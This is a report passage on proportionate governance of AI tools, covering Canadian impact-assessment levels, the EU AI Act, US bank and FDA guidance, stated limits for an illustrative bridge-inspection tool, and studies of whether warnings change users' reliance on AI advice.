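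There is a case for the deduction, because good safeguards lower the risk and a department that gets no credit for them may do only the minimum. But the safeguards that earn the deduction can't replace the human decision-maker it removes. An audit trail helps someone work out afterwards why the system turned down a claim, whereas a human decision-maker might have prevented the refusal. A privacy assessment, which also earns credit, has no bearing on whether the refusal was right. It would be safer to let each mitigation relax only the requirements it can replace.

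According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, only a new assessment can change a level. A department gets credit for the mitigation it reports in the questionnaire, but can't lower its level afterwards by carrying out the measures the directive requires at that level.

The deduction changes the level only for systems near a boundary. Raw scores from about 44 to 49 drop from Level II to Level I, those from about 86 to 99 drop from Level III to Level II, and those from about 129 to 149 drop from Level IV to Level III. These ranges widen as scores rise because the deduction is 15% of the score, so the widest range applies to the systems with the most at stake. Deducting a fixed number of points would make the ranges equally wide.

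### When nobody knows the answer

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* requires departments that don't know the answer to a question to choose the option with the lowest score. An earlier edition has the same instruction.

If the team behind the disability benefit system can't answer four questions that would each have added 3 points, the raw score falls from 95 to 83, or 49%. The system then drops to Level II without any mitigation, so the team has an incentive not to find out the answers. Under the cautious rule for influence, by contrast, a deployer that has not measured influence rates it as high.

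The instruction makes some sense early on. Departments complete the assessment at the start of the design phase, when many answers don't exist yet, and again before launch. If every unknown counted as the worst case, a large share of new projects would begin at Level III or IV. By the second assessment, though, the department has built the system and can usually find the missing answers. A better rule would give unknowns the lowest score in the first assessment and the highest in the second.

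Peer review offers some protection against rating errors. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, reviewers first check the answers and confirm the level. If the assessment needs updating, they should wait for the department to resolve the discrepancies before continuing. But peer review starts at Level II, so if the unknown answers bring a system down to Level I, no outside expert sees the error that most needs correcting.

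### A single threshold

For costly and dangerous decisions, the EU's AI Act relies mainly on whether a system is classified as high-risk. High-risk systems carry a long list of duties, while others carry far fewer. A developer whose product falls just short of the classification avoids nearly all the work, so the overlap in the Commission's examples of anomaly detection for electricity grids matters a great deal.

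Requirements above the line can still vary somewhat. In a checklist on human intervention in automated decisions, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2026) recommends matching oversight to the risk, with more formal and fail-safe arrangements where people's rights are at high risk and lighter ones elsewhere.

Some of the Act's relief depends on company size instead. Small and medium-sized firms could already use simplified technical documentation, and the Commission's proposal for the 2026 amendments extended this to somewhat larger companies, according to a summary on IPEX, a platform for exchanging EU parliamentary documents. Company size is a poor guide to how much harm an error can cause, since a missed crack is just as dangerous whether the tool came from a ten-person company or a large one. The better argument for such relief is that small firms find paperwork harder to afford.

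One advantage of a single threshold over Canada's four levels is that a regulator that wants to fine a company only has to establish whether the product meets it. This matters because the Act, unlike the Canadian directive, is a law that binds private firms.

### Guidance that nobody enforces

US bank regulators have chosen a looser design. In April 2011, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Reserve issued guidance on model risk, the danger of relying on a model that is wrong or misused. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017. On 17 April 2026, the three agencies replaced it with new guidance, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2 and the OCC published with Bulletin 2026-13, *Model Risk Management* (2026).

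The new guidance has no numbered levels. The law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) explains that a bank considers a model's "materiality" and its "inherent risk", which covers its complexity, assumptions and data. Materiality combines the model's purpose with how much the bank's decisions depend on it, so it is similar to influence and consequence combined. If a model is immaterial and its inherent risk is low, the bank may do no more than keep it on a list and monitor its performance. For other models, each bank decides how much more to do.

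A bank that ignores the guidance will face no supervisory criticism for doing so. But a footnote preserves the agencies' power to act against violations of law and against unsafe practices that result from poor model management. In effect, regulators would wait until a bank had taken an unsafe risk before stepping in.

One reason the agencies loosened the rules was that banks, particularly small ones, were applying the 2011 guidance more rigidly than intended, according to industry feedback and OCC commentary reported by Orrick. The OCC had already clarified in 2025 that community banks did not need to validate their models every year. The 2011 guidance was aimed mostly at banks with at least $1 billion in assets, and the new version is aimed mostly at those with more than $30 billion.

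However, the agencies also cut some useful detail. The 2011 guidance discussed override analysis, in which a bank studies cases where staff overruled a model. Overrides are some of the best evidence of whether people still exercise judgement. The 2011 guidance also covered reporting lines and pay, so that a model's validators would not depend on its builders. The new guidance treats the rigour of the review as more important than the reviewers' position in the organisation. That is true of any single review, but a reviewer whose bonus depends on the model's launch has a reason to be less rigorous.

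The new guidance excludes generative AI and agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with some independence, because, according to the OCC, both are new and changing quickly. The guidance therefore covers a statistical model that estimates loan losses but not a chatbot that advises a loan officer. The exclusion is understandable, because many of the standard methods compare a numerical estimate with what later happened, and a chatbot's advice often contains no such number. But it leaves banks with less specific guidance for the tools they have the least experience using. Banks must still manage these tools under their general risk policies, and the agencies announced in April that they would ask for information about how banks use them.

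For an organisation that writes its own rules, such as the road authority, a short ladder seems the best of the three designs. A single threshold would probably treat use A and use B alike, even though one risks a misplaced photograph and the other $2 million. Guidance like the bank regulators' could separate them, but only if the authority applied it strictly even when a deadline was close. With a ladder, the authority decides in advance what each rating requires, and an auditor can later check whether it complied.

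### The argument for proportionality

The main argument for making requirements rise with the rating has four premises:

1. The harm from a wrong output varies greatly between uses.
2. Checks cost time and money, and every organisation has a limited amount of both.
3. The same amount of checking prevents more harm where a wrong output would do more harm.
4. Someone can tell in advance which uses are the dangerous ones.

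If all four are true, an organisation that checks every use equally will spend too much effort on harmless outputs and too little on dangerous ones.

The first two premises are hard to dispute. The Government of Canada's guide suggests allowing one to three months for a peer review, and the reviewers need at least five years of relevant experience or an acceptable mix of education and work. Few departments could arrange such a review for every spreadsheet.

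With the bridge tool, how engineers divide their time can make a large difference. Suppose, for illustration, that the authority has 400 hours of engineers' time a year, and that 500 of its 10,000 photographs bear on whether a bridge stays open. Divided equally, that is 2.4 minutes per photograph. If the engineers instead spend 20 minutes on each of the 500, they still have almost a minute and a half for each of the others. Spending all their time on the 500 would allow 48 minutes each, but the extra 28 minutes would probably reveal little, and nobody would look at the other 9,500.

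The third premise is less secure. It fails if the extra checks don't work, and automation bias can make them worthless. The ladder is useful only if its measures work, so the organisation has to test them separately.

Fairness is another reason for requirements to rise with the stakes, and it doesn't depend on cost. In Canadian administrative law, officials owe a person more fairness when the decision is more significant. The 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's directive includes this principle among its definitions. Someone who may lose a disability benefit is owed an explanation even if the department could prevent more harm by spending the time on other cases. The fairness and cost arguments can lead to different conclusions about how much any one person should get. Fairness also supports a minimum requirement at the lowest level, like the notice that the 2024 draft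 adds at Level I.

Most of the objections to proportionality concern the fourth premise.

### Do thresholds invite gaming?

Any threshold gives people a reason to end up on the easier side of it. In the disability benefit example, a department could avoid having humans decide thousands of cases by finding one more mitigation point or leaving four questions unanswered. A team that wants to launch can get below the threshold without lying, by interpreting each doubtful question in its own favour.

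The usual safeguard is to have someone else check the rating. Canada does this through peer review and by requiring departments to publish their assessments, so that outsiders can question the answers. This helps, but the department chooses the reviewers and may pay them, which the guide lists as a possible conflict of interest, and Level I systems have no reviewers. Sending a random sample of Level I assessments to an outside expert would close much of that gap at little cost.

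Another reply is to make each boundary matter less. If the requirement for a human decision applied in stages, first to refusals and then to all decisions, a department would gain less by moving from 51% to 50%.

Abolishing the levels wouldn't end gaming, because no set of rules covers everything. If every automated decision system faced the same heavy requirements, a department would have a strong reason to argue that its software was not one. Canada's directive, for example, doesn't cover software that only checks whether an applicant has filled in the mandatory fields, and a team could try to describe a more ambitious program in those terms. The possibility of gaming is a good reason to check ratings, but not to treat every use alike.

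### Do strict rules push people towards other tools?

If the approved bridge tool requires a long form and a two-week wait, an engineer in a hurry may upload the photograph to a public chatbot instead. The chatbot has no stated limits for cracks in concrete, and the authority won't know that anyone used it. This effect is hard to measure because people seldom report using unapproved tools.

A stricter rule can make the overall result worse if it leads engineers to avoid the approved tool. Suppose that tool, with heavy checks, misses 1% of serious cracks, while the chatbot misses 10%. If the checks are so slow that engineers use the chatbot for 30% of their photographs, the authority misses 3.7% of serious cracks overall (0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 10%). With lighter checks, the approved tool might miss 2%, but if engineers used the chatbot for only 5% of photographs, the overall figure would fall to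 2.4%. These numbers are illustrative, and the stricter rule would give the better result if engineers evaded it less often.

This objection counts more strongly against applying strict requirements to every use than against requirements that rise with the rating. If low-rated uses need only a short form, engineers have little reason to avoid the approved tool for most of their work. The objection still holds for the highest-rated uses, where the checks are necessarily slow.

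It helps to attach the rules to the decision rather than the technology. The Canadian directive covers simple rules, statistical models and generative AI, so an officer who switches from an approved scoring system to a chatbot is still subject to it. A bank that replaces a statistical model with a generative one, however, moves outside the US bank guidance, even if the loans and the possible losses are the same. Broad coverage alone won't stop an engineer from breaking the rules in private, so the authority also needs to make the approved route reasonably quick.

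### Do ratings go out of date?

A rating can become outdated as the tool's use changes. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments to review their assessments on a schedule and whenever a system's functions or scope change. It suggests more frequent reviews for Level III and IV systems, and for those that handle many cases or operate in fast-changing conditions.

The Government of Canada's guide on scope calls for a new assessment after changes such as upgrading the system's analytical abilities, applying it to a different group of people or using it for another service. Security patches, routine maintenance and retraining that doesn't significantly affect how the system works don't require one. The list is practical, but the team that would have to redo the assessment will often be the one judging what "significantly" means. Testing the system on the same set of cases before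 and after retraining would give a firmer answer. For example, the road authority could require a new rating if more than 1% of the tool's readings changed.

Changes to the work around the software are harder to handle. For example, the road authority might cancel the routine inspections on which use B's medium rating depends, and a list of software changes would not include this. The authority has to name such events in advance, so that cancelling an inspection, cutting the number of reviewers or doubling the number of photographs also triggers a new rating.

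Records of how people use the tool can reveal slower changes. The 2024 draft of the Canadian directive would have departments document complaints, unexpected effects and cases where people overrode the system. If the number of overrides falls steadily while the tool's accuracy stays the same, people are probably relying on it more, and its influence rating should rise. AIGS Canada wants departments to monitor advanced systems continuously. This would reveal such changes sooner than scheduled reviews, but it would cost too much for a system that sorts an archive, so how often departments review a system can depend on its rating.

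The rating method changes too. *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* (Kaye, 2024) describes repeated revisions to the criteria, requirements and scoring since 2019. A Level II rating from 2020 and one from 2026 may therefore rest on different questions. An organisation that revises its own scheme should record which version produced each rating and re-rate its most dangerous uses first.

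## Writing down what the tool can and cannot be used for

Use B of the bridge tool keeps its medium rating only while routine inspections continue, and the developer has test results only for concrete. An engineer who joins the road authority next year will know neither fact unless someone writes it down. A full set of stated limits covers six things:

1. The intended use, including what users may decide with the outputs.
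2. Excluded uses, especially those a customer might otherwise expect, such as deciding that a bridge can stay open.
3. Input conditions, such as the material, the light and the camera.
4. Measured error rates for each type of case.
5. Known failures, such as mistaking the seams left by wooden moulds for cracks.
6. What to do with a case outside the limits, and who does it.

The sixth item is easy to neglect, but an engineer whose photograph shows a steel girder still has to deal with the girder. "Treat the girder as uninspected and book a site visit within a week" gives the engineer a specific next step, while "Consult a qualified engineer" doesn't help a reader who is one.

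The developer should also distinguish cases where the tool did badly from cases where nobody has tested it. The authority should not use the tool on steel if it failed there, but could run its own trial if nobody has tested it on steel.

### Error rates by type of case

If the bridge tool misreads 200 of 10,000 photographs, its developer can truthfully advertise it as 98% accurate. But if only 200 of those photographs show a serious crack, a program that answered "no crack" every time would be 98% accurate too. (All the figures about the tool are illustrative.)

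Suppose the 200 errors consist of 10 missed cracks and 190 false alarms. The tool then gives 380 "crack" readings, half of them wrong, and 9,620 "no crack" readings, of which about one in 960 is wrong. An engineer acting on a reading needs these error rates more than the overall accuracy, and they depend on how common cracks are. On a network of older bridges, where 1,000 of 10,000 photographs show a crack, the same tool would miss 50, and about one "no crack" reading in 180 would be wrong. The developer therefore has to state how many test photographs showed cracks, so that the authority can judge whether its own bridges are similar.

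The miss rate can also vary with the conditions:

| Light on the concrete | Serious cracks tested | Missed | Miss rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full daylight | 160 | 4 | 2.5% | 1% to 6% |
| Daylight with shadow | 40 | 6 | 15% | 7% to 29% |
| Both | 200 | 10 | 5% | 3% to 9% |

The overall miss rate of 5% is twice the rate in full daylight and a third of the rate in shadow, so it misleads engineers in both conditions. The confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the test results reasonably well. With only 40 cracks in shadow, the developer can't tell whether the tool misses one in fourteen or more than one in four. Even if the tool missed none of the cracks in a test on wet concrete, the true miss rate could still be around 10% if the test included only 30 cracks.

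Splitting the results by light, material, distance and crack width at once would leave only a handful of cracks in each group. The developer would do better to choose a few splits before the test, where there is reason to expect a difference, and collect enough cracks for each.

### Instructions for use under the EU AI Act

Article 13 of the AI Act sets the minimum content of the instructions that come with a high-risk system. Under the official text in the European Commission's *Article 13*, the developer must give deployers "concise, complete, correct and clear information" that they can understand. The instructions have to include:

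- the developer's identity and contact details, and the system's intended purpose;
- the accuracy that the developer measured and that deployers can expect, with the metrics used and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect it;
- known or foreseeable circumstances, including foreseeable misuse, that may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights;
- where appropriate, specifications for the input data and performance for particular groups of people;
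- where applicable, information that helps deployers to interpret the output;
- any changes to the system that the developer planned when it first assessed the system's conformity with the Act;
- the arrangements for human oversight;
- the hardware the system needs, its expected lifetime and its maintenance, including software updates;
- where relevant, how to collect and read the system's logs.

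If the bridge tool counted as high-risk in use C, its developer would have to disclose that shadow affects accuracy. The developer would also have to warn about the foreseeable case of an engineer keeping a bridge open based on the tool's reading alone. The requirement for accuracy figures also covers robustness and cybersecurity.

A developer could still satisfy the list's wording with fairly weak limits. It could give one overall accuracy figure and name shadow as a factor without measuring its effect, because the explicit provision for separate performance figures covers groups of people, not types of concrete. The list also has no separate item on handling cases outside the limits. A road authority that wants error rates for each condition, or a procedure for steel girders, should ask for them in the contract.

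Much of this information exists only if someone collects it during development. A developer that starts writing the instructions after the last test may find that nobody recorded which photographs had shadows. aai-institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information* matches items in Article 13 to engineering practices that can supply the required information, such as explainability techniques for helping deployers interpret an output.

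### Labels on medical devices in the US

US regulations require a medical device's labelling to contain adequate directions for use, meaning directions that allow a layperson, or a licensed practitioner in the case of a prescription device, to use it safely for its intended purposes. "Labelling" covers the label on the box and the written and graphic material that accompanies the device.

The FDA recommends ways to meet this requirement in its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, which is separate from its draft on drugs. The recommendations don't bind manufacturers, but they are stricter about measurement than Article 13. Manufacturers would give a confidence interval with every performance estimate and explain how performance differs across important subgroups, which would generally include different kinds of patients, sites and data-collection equipment. For a system that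 uses images from an X-ray machine, the labelling would list the compatible machines and the acceptable ways of taking the image.

Some devices let a hospital choose the operating point, the setting that determines how strong the evidence must be before the software raises an alarm. The FDA wants the labelling to give the performance at each operating point and explain how users can see which one is active. The bridge tool's documentation needs the same information. If the authority turns up the tool's sensitivity, it will miss fewer cracks and raise more false alarms, and the developer's published rates will no longer apply.

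The FDA also wants manufacturers to disclose limitations too minor for a formal warning. Its example is a model whose training data included only a few patients with a rare form of a disease. If the model suggests that form as a diagnosis, the doctor would benefit from knowing how few such patients it was trained on.

Even the names of the inputs can be ambiguous. A hospital and a manufacturer may both have a data field labelled "sex", but one may record sex at birth and the other what patients report, so the FDA suggests defining such terms explicitly. A bridge inspector and a developer could also mean different things by "hairline crack" unless the developer gives a width in millimetres.

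The FDA suggests a model card, a short standard summary of a model's uses, evidence and limitations, as an optional way to organise all this information. It also encourages manufacturers to put important information in the software itself, so that users see it when and where they need it. The bridge tool, for example, could show its miss rate for shaded photographs beside a reading from one.

### Safety manuals and assumptions of use

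Like AI developers, companies that supply safety components often don't know which product their component will end up in. Under IEC 61508, a general standard for the safety of electronic control systems, the supplier gives its customers a safety manual. The manual describes what the component does, the ways it can fail and, for hardware, how often. It also covers the environment the component can tolerate, the tests it needs during its life and the constraints on its use.

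For vehicle electronics, ISO 26262 lets a supplier develop a "safety element out of context", a component designed without a particular vehicle in mind. The supplier writes down its assumptions about the vehicle, often called assumptions of use. For example, the maker of a microcontroller may assume that a separate circuit will reset the chip if it freezes. The company that builds the chip into a braking system, the integrator, must check that its design includes such a circuit. If it doesn't, the integrator has to add one, get the component changed or show that the system is safe without one.

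An input condition such as "concrete only" concerns what goes into the tool, while an assumption of use concerns the people and equipment around it. The bridge tool's developer might write three:

- An engineer inspects every bridge at least once every two years, whatever the tool reports.
- The authority removes blurred photographs before the tool reads them.
- The authority uses a camera and lens from the approved list.

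Before using the tool, the authority would confirm each assumption in writing, with evidence such as an inspection schedule. This would require more of the authority than just receiving a manual. If a manager later proposed cancelling the inspections, the signed list would show that the tool's safety depended on them.

Writing down an assumption doesn't help if the people who need it can't find it. In June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight. Its guidance software, reused from Ariane 4, failed because a value related to horizontal velocity was too large for the number format it was being converted to. Engineers had left that conversion unprotected because the value could not grow so large on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster. The official inquiry found no justification for the decision in the code, and concluded that the volume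 of documentation had in effect hidden the assumption from outside reviewers. A short list of assumptions that the integrator has to sign is harder to overlook.

### General notices in consumer and business AI

Terms for general-purpose AI products tend to be much less specific. In the Copilot consumer terms that took effect on 24 October 2025, Microsoft (2025) writes that "Copilot is for entertainment purposes only" and advises users not to rely on it for important advice. It also advises them to check Copilot's information before they make decisions or act, which presumes that they use it for more than entertainment. The terms also cover purchases made through Copilot and tasks it carries out, and make the user solely responsible for the results of those tasks.

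According to Android Authority's *Microsoft put the same disclaimer on Copilot that a psychic uses* (2026), other AI companies also warn users to double-check outputs, but Microsoft's wording goes quite a bit further. The stronger wording is no more informative. The terms don't define "entertainment" or "important" and give no error rates, so a user can't work out whether a question about a train timetable or a rash falls within the limits.

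Microsoft has since backed away from the phrase. In April 2026, it told Windows Latest (2026) that Copilot is for all kinds of use, not just entertainment. ITPro's *That language is no longer reflective of how Copilot is used today* reports that Microsoft also confirmed the terms needed updating.

Usage policies, in which AI companies set conditions for their customers, can be more precise. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which the policy tracker ConductAtlas dates to 12 November 2026, has extra requirements for "high-risk" recommendations in eleven areas. Examples include diagnosing a condition, adjusting a dose, advising someone what to do in a specific legal case, and giving someone a personal recommendation to buy or sell particular investments. "A qualified person must meaningfully review" such a recommendation before it reaches someone who might rely on it, or before anyone uses it to carry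 out a decision. The reviewer needs relevant training or experience, a licence where the law requires one, and the authority to change the recommendation. The person affected must also be told that AI produced it.

The policy exempts general information, such as an explanation of how a treatment works that isn't specific to anyone's circumstances. It also doesn't require human review of some decisions that are wholly in the individual's favour, such as paying an insurance claim. This second exemption fits the policy's purpose of protecting individuals, but an insurer that wants to avoid paying false claims needs its own rule.

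A company that builds a medical product on Claude, Anthropic's model, can tell from the policy whether a clinician must review the outputs. But the policy contains no error rates, so it doesn't show the clinician how often Claude misreads a blood test. The company has to measure that for its own product.

The policy exempts business operations that don't advise or decide about a specific person, and none of its eleven areas covers the safety of structures. So if the road authority built its bridge tool on Claude, it could probably use the readings to keep a bridge open without the review that the policy requires for a tax return. Separate conditions would apply if the tool lowered barriers without a person approving each action and those barriers could strike someone. A qualified person would have to be able to stop the equipment at any time, and a controller independent of the model would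 have to enforce limits such as speed and force.

This exemption is narrower than an earlier one. In a 2025 update, Anthropic applied its high-risk requirements only to outputs that reach consumers and exempted dealings between businesses.

### Limits for the bridge tool's three uses

"AI can make mistakes" is true of the bridge tool in every use, and no engineer could act on it. The developer could replace it with the following limits, all of them illustrative:

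| | A: sorting an archive | B: ordering a repair | C: keeping a bridge open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Filing photographs so that staff can find them | Choosing sites for an engineer to visit | Pointing out cracks to an engineer who also inspects the bridge independently |
| Excluded use | Counting cracks to set a budget | Commissioning work without a site visit | Keeping a bridge open because the tool found no crack |
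| Material | Concrete | Concrete | Concrete |
| Lighting | Daylight, with or without shadow | Daylight, with or without shadow | Daylight with no shadow on the concrete |
| Crack width | At least 0.3 mm | At least 1 mm | At least 0.3 mm |
| Camera distance | Up to 3 m | Up to 3 m | Up to 1 m |
| Outside the limits | File under "unsorted" | Retake the photograph or visit the site | Treat the surface as uninspected; the duty engineer examines it within 24 hours |

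The minimum crack width is larger in use B because a false alarm is the worse error there, and a stain or seam is less likely to be mistaken for a crack a millimetre wide. In use C, where missing a crack is worse, the developer excludes shadow and brings the camera closer.

The limits on camera distance and crack width depend on each other. Suppose the approved camera's images are 6,000 pixels wide and cover 1.5 metres of concrete from 3 metres away. Each pixel covers 0.25 millimetres, so a crack 0.3 millimetres wide is barely wider than a pixel. At 1 metre, the same crack is between three and four pixels wide. If a phone's images are 4,000 pixels wide and cover 4 metres of concrete, each pixel covers a full millimetre, and the crack could be invisible in the image even though the engineer stood at the permitted distance. A limit of "up to 3 metres" therefore works only for a named camera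 and lens.

The developer would also have to retest the tool at 1 metre before giving a miss rate for use C. The 2.5% rate for full daylight came from photographs taken at up to 3 metres, so it may be too high or too low for the closer range.

### How limits fail

Some limits are too vague to apply. Two engineers told to "use good-quality photographs taken in adequate light" could easily disagree about a photograph with a faint shadow. The developer can find such wording by giving several engineers the same 20 photographs and asking which ones fall within the limits. If they disagree about six of them, the limit needs a number, an example picture or an automatic check. A number helps only if the user can measure it. Few engineers can judge millimetres per pixel by eye, so the software should calculate it.

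Marketing can contradict a limit. Microsoft was heavily promoting Copilot's business uses while its consumer terms restricted it to entertainment, as Android Authority points out. The restriction covers individuals and not business customers, according to Office Watch's *Microsoft Calls Copilot “Entertainment Only” While Selling It as a Productivity Tool*, which makes the contradiction smaller. But someone who uses one Copilot at work and another at home has to know that the same name covers products with different terms. Microsoft's *Updates* lists a change to its consumer services agreement, effective 30 September 2026, that clarifies which versions of Copilot the agreement covers. A developer that sells several products under one name should print the exact product and version on every set of limits.

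An exclusion can also cover the use people buy the tool for. The bridge tool's developer excludes keeping a bridge open on the tool's reading alone, which is what the authority first intended for use C. That exclusion is honest if the developer lacks evidence for that use and doesn't advertise the tool for it. The authority can still save time by using the tool to sort its archive and choose which sites to visit. If the developer excluded "all decisions about bridges", nobody would have a reason to buy the tool, and the developer would presumably expect customers to ignore the exclusion. A buyer can test for this by crossing out every excluded use and asking whether the tool would still be worth its price.

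It's harder to tell whether Anthropic's conditions for medical use cover people who ask a chatbot about their own symptoms. The policy's medical area includes interpreting an individual's symptoms to provide a diagnosis, but the conditions apply to people who use Claude "to provide a recommendation", and a patient asking for themselves may not be doing that. If the conditions do apply, the patient would need a clinician to review each answer first, which few would arrange. If they don't, the requirement for human review doesn't cover one of the most common ways to get medical advice from a chatbot.

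Written limits can also become outdated as the product changes. In October 2025, Microsoft rewrote the Copilot terms to make them clearer and added sections on shopping and automated tasks, but still called the product entertainment. Microsoft's *Summary of Changes* for its business terms records a clarification on the responsible use of AI output on 15 November 2026. A customer who read either set of terms only when signing up may be relying on an old version.

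An update to an AI tool can also make its stated error rates wrong. A new version of the bridge tool may miss fewer cracks overall but more of those in shadow, so the developer has to repeat the test for each condition. US device makers can get advance permission for some updates through a predetermined change control plan, which describes the intended changes and lets them be made without a new submission. The FDA finalised guidance on these plans in December 2024, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance*, and Yoo (2025) describes a further final version from August 2025. Advance permission speeds up software updates, which makes it more important to update the labelling at the same time.

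The bridge tool's developer could give the limits a version number and have the software check that it matches its own. If the numbers didn't match, the tool could keep sorting the archive, where a mistake has minor consequences, but would withhold its readings in uses B and C until the developer published new limits.

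## Whether warnings change what users do

An engineer who has read that the bridge tool misses more cracks in shadow may still accept its "no crack" reading of a shaded photograph. Warnings and stated limits prevent harm only if people act on them, and safety engineers avoid counting on that. They first remove hazards through design where they can, then guard against those that remain, and finally warn people about the rest.

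### Why warnings come last

ISO 12100, the international standard on the safety of machinery, sets out this rule as three steps. *3-step Method*, a guide from the industrial sensor maker Keyence, lists them in order of priority: inherently safe design, then safeguards and complementary protective measures, then information for use. The designer of a metal press might first make the gap too narrow for a finger, then fit a guard, and finally add a warning sign. An earlier edition of the standard (ISO, 2003) explained that safe design comes first because it is likely to keep working, whereas guards may fail, people may get round them, and users may not follow the information.

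ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, uses the same order: safe design and manufacture, then protective measures, then safety information and, where appropriate, training. An annex to its 2012 European edition did not allow manufacturers to claim any further reduction in risk from the information they gave users.

The EU's AI Act applies a similar sequence to high-risk systems. Article 9(5), as published by the European Commission, requires the developer to eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible". Where appropriate, the developer must add mitigation and control measures for risks it can't eliminate. It must also give deployers the instructions that Article 13 requires and, where appropriate, training. The Act doesn't specify how much a warning may lower the assessed risk, so a developer could still overstate the warning's effect.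 But a developer would find it hard to defend a warning about a fault it could have fixed, because the Act requires design changes where they are technically feasible.

A warning counts for little as a safeguard because it leaves the hazard in place. Suppose, as before, that the bridge tool misses 10 serious cracks a year, 6 of them in shadow (illustrative figures). If the tool declines shaded photographs, it can't pass those 6 as sound, even when the engineer is tired. With only a warning about shadow, the tool still passes all 6, and the engineer has to catch them. A warning can also stop working without anyone noticing. A missing guard on a press is easy to see, but an engineer who has stopped reading a warning looks much like one who reads it every time.

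### From doubt to a different decision

Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, review research on how people respond to false information from AI tools. They separate skepticism, verification and reliance, and point out that people can try to verify an answer without succeeding. For a warning on the bridge tool to prevent harm, the engineer has to take four steps:

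1. Doubt: suspect that this "no crack" reading may be wrong.
2. Check: open the photograph at full size and search it.
3. Check successfully: find the crack.
4. Act differently: send an inspector or close the bridge.

A warning loses some of its effect at each step. If it makes half of the engineers doubt a reading, half of those engineers check it, nine in ten checks find the crack, and nine in ten of those discoveries change the decision, then the warning prevents about 20% of the errors (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9), or about 2 of the 10 missed cracks.

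When a warning fails, the remedy depends on whether the user failed to doubt the output or failed to verify it. An engineer who never doubted the reading may need a clearer warning, while one who looked for an error and found none may need a sharper photograph. Most research can't distinguish these cases. All 18 studies that Blanchard and colleagues tabulate cover reliance, while six cover verification and only two cover skepticism.

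In *Effects of a Safety User Interface Bundle on Verification Intentions*, Yu, Chen and colleagues showed 200 Chinese adults aged 60 or over screenshots of a chatbot's answers. Half also saw source labels and a reminder to check. These additions raised people's stated intention to verify from 4.41 to 4.72 on a seven-point scale but barely changed their intention to rely on the answer. Of those who saw the additions, 42% opened a panel of source information, compared with 27% of the others, but that difference could be due to chance.

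Opening the panel was also a weak way to check an answer. The labels were generic, such as "authoritative source A", and the panel held only a brief neutral note, so users could hardly have spotted a wrong answer by reading it.

### General warnings about errors

A general warning is easy to add because a developer can write one sentence and show it everywhere. In a randomised trial that Blanchard and colleagues summarise, medical students used ChatGPT to help with diagnoses. The standard warning that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how they took its advice.

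*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) reported a slightly better result. The researchers recruited 400 people online and offered small bonuses for correct answers. Each person answered two logic questions from the US law school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They answered alone, saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and then answered again. The researchers supplied correct and incorrect advice on the logic questions equally often.

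One group saw plain advice. Another saw the same advice with a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". A third saw highlighting on the words with the highest model uncertainty, and a fourth saw advice that supported an answer without stating it.

The researchers wanted to know whether people could tell good advice from bad, which they call appropriate reliance. They divided the share of good advice that people followed by the share of bad advice that people followed, counting only cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer. A ratio of 1 means that people followed both equally often. The results for the logic questions were:

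| Version of the advice | Good advice followed | Bad advice followed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| With disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
| Answer left implicit | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

All three changes made people follow bad advice less often, but only the disclaimer improved the ratio by a statistically significant amount. On the jar estimates, the disclaimer had no statistically significant effect under any of the researchers' three definitions of "following". Even on the logic questions, the four groups' final accuracy did not differ significantly. The researchers made many comparisons without correcting for their number, so one positive result (p = 0.04) could easily be due to chance.

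Each person in the disclaimer group saw the sentence only four times, and Bo and colleagues caution that people may learn to ignore it. An engineer who reads 10,000 photographs a year would see it about 40 times every working day.

Their experiment makes general caution look less harmful than it usually is, because so much of the advice was wrong. Suppose the bridge tool makes 400 recommendations, 20 of them wrong, and engineers normally follow them all. If a warning makes the engineers reject one in ten at random, they will on average reject 2 wrong recommendations and 38 correct ones. A warning for an accurate tool therefore has to help people find the errors, because making them warier of everything mostly leads them to reject good advice.

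### Stating the error rate

An error rate is more informative than a reminder that errors happen. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested both kinds of message in three experiments. Participants played doctors and judged whether pictures of invented tissue samples had more dark or light cells. An AI system suggested an answer for each of 60 samples and was wrong on 10, all with the same 60–40 split of colours. Participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI.

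The table shows how often people misclassified the type of sample that the AI got wrong. The figures for experiment 2 are averages across two groups of almost equal size.

| Experiment | Message | Errors with AI on | Errors after AI was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 people) | No information | 29% | 19% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 2 (198 people) | No warning | 30% | 28% |
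| 2 | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 3 (243 people) | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | General warning, never had AI | 4% | 6% |

In Vicente and Matute's experiment 1, people who read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong made fewer errors than people who read nothing about accuracy. The difference was significant only in the second half of the AI-assisted phase, after the uninformed group had begun to follow the AI more. Vicente and Matute recommend emphasising the risk of error over the accuracy rate. The "20% wrong" group did make fewer errors than the "80% correct" group, but that difference was not statistically significant. The evidence for stating the error rate is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular wording.

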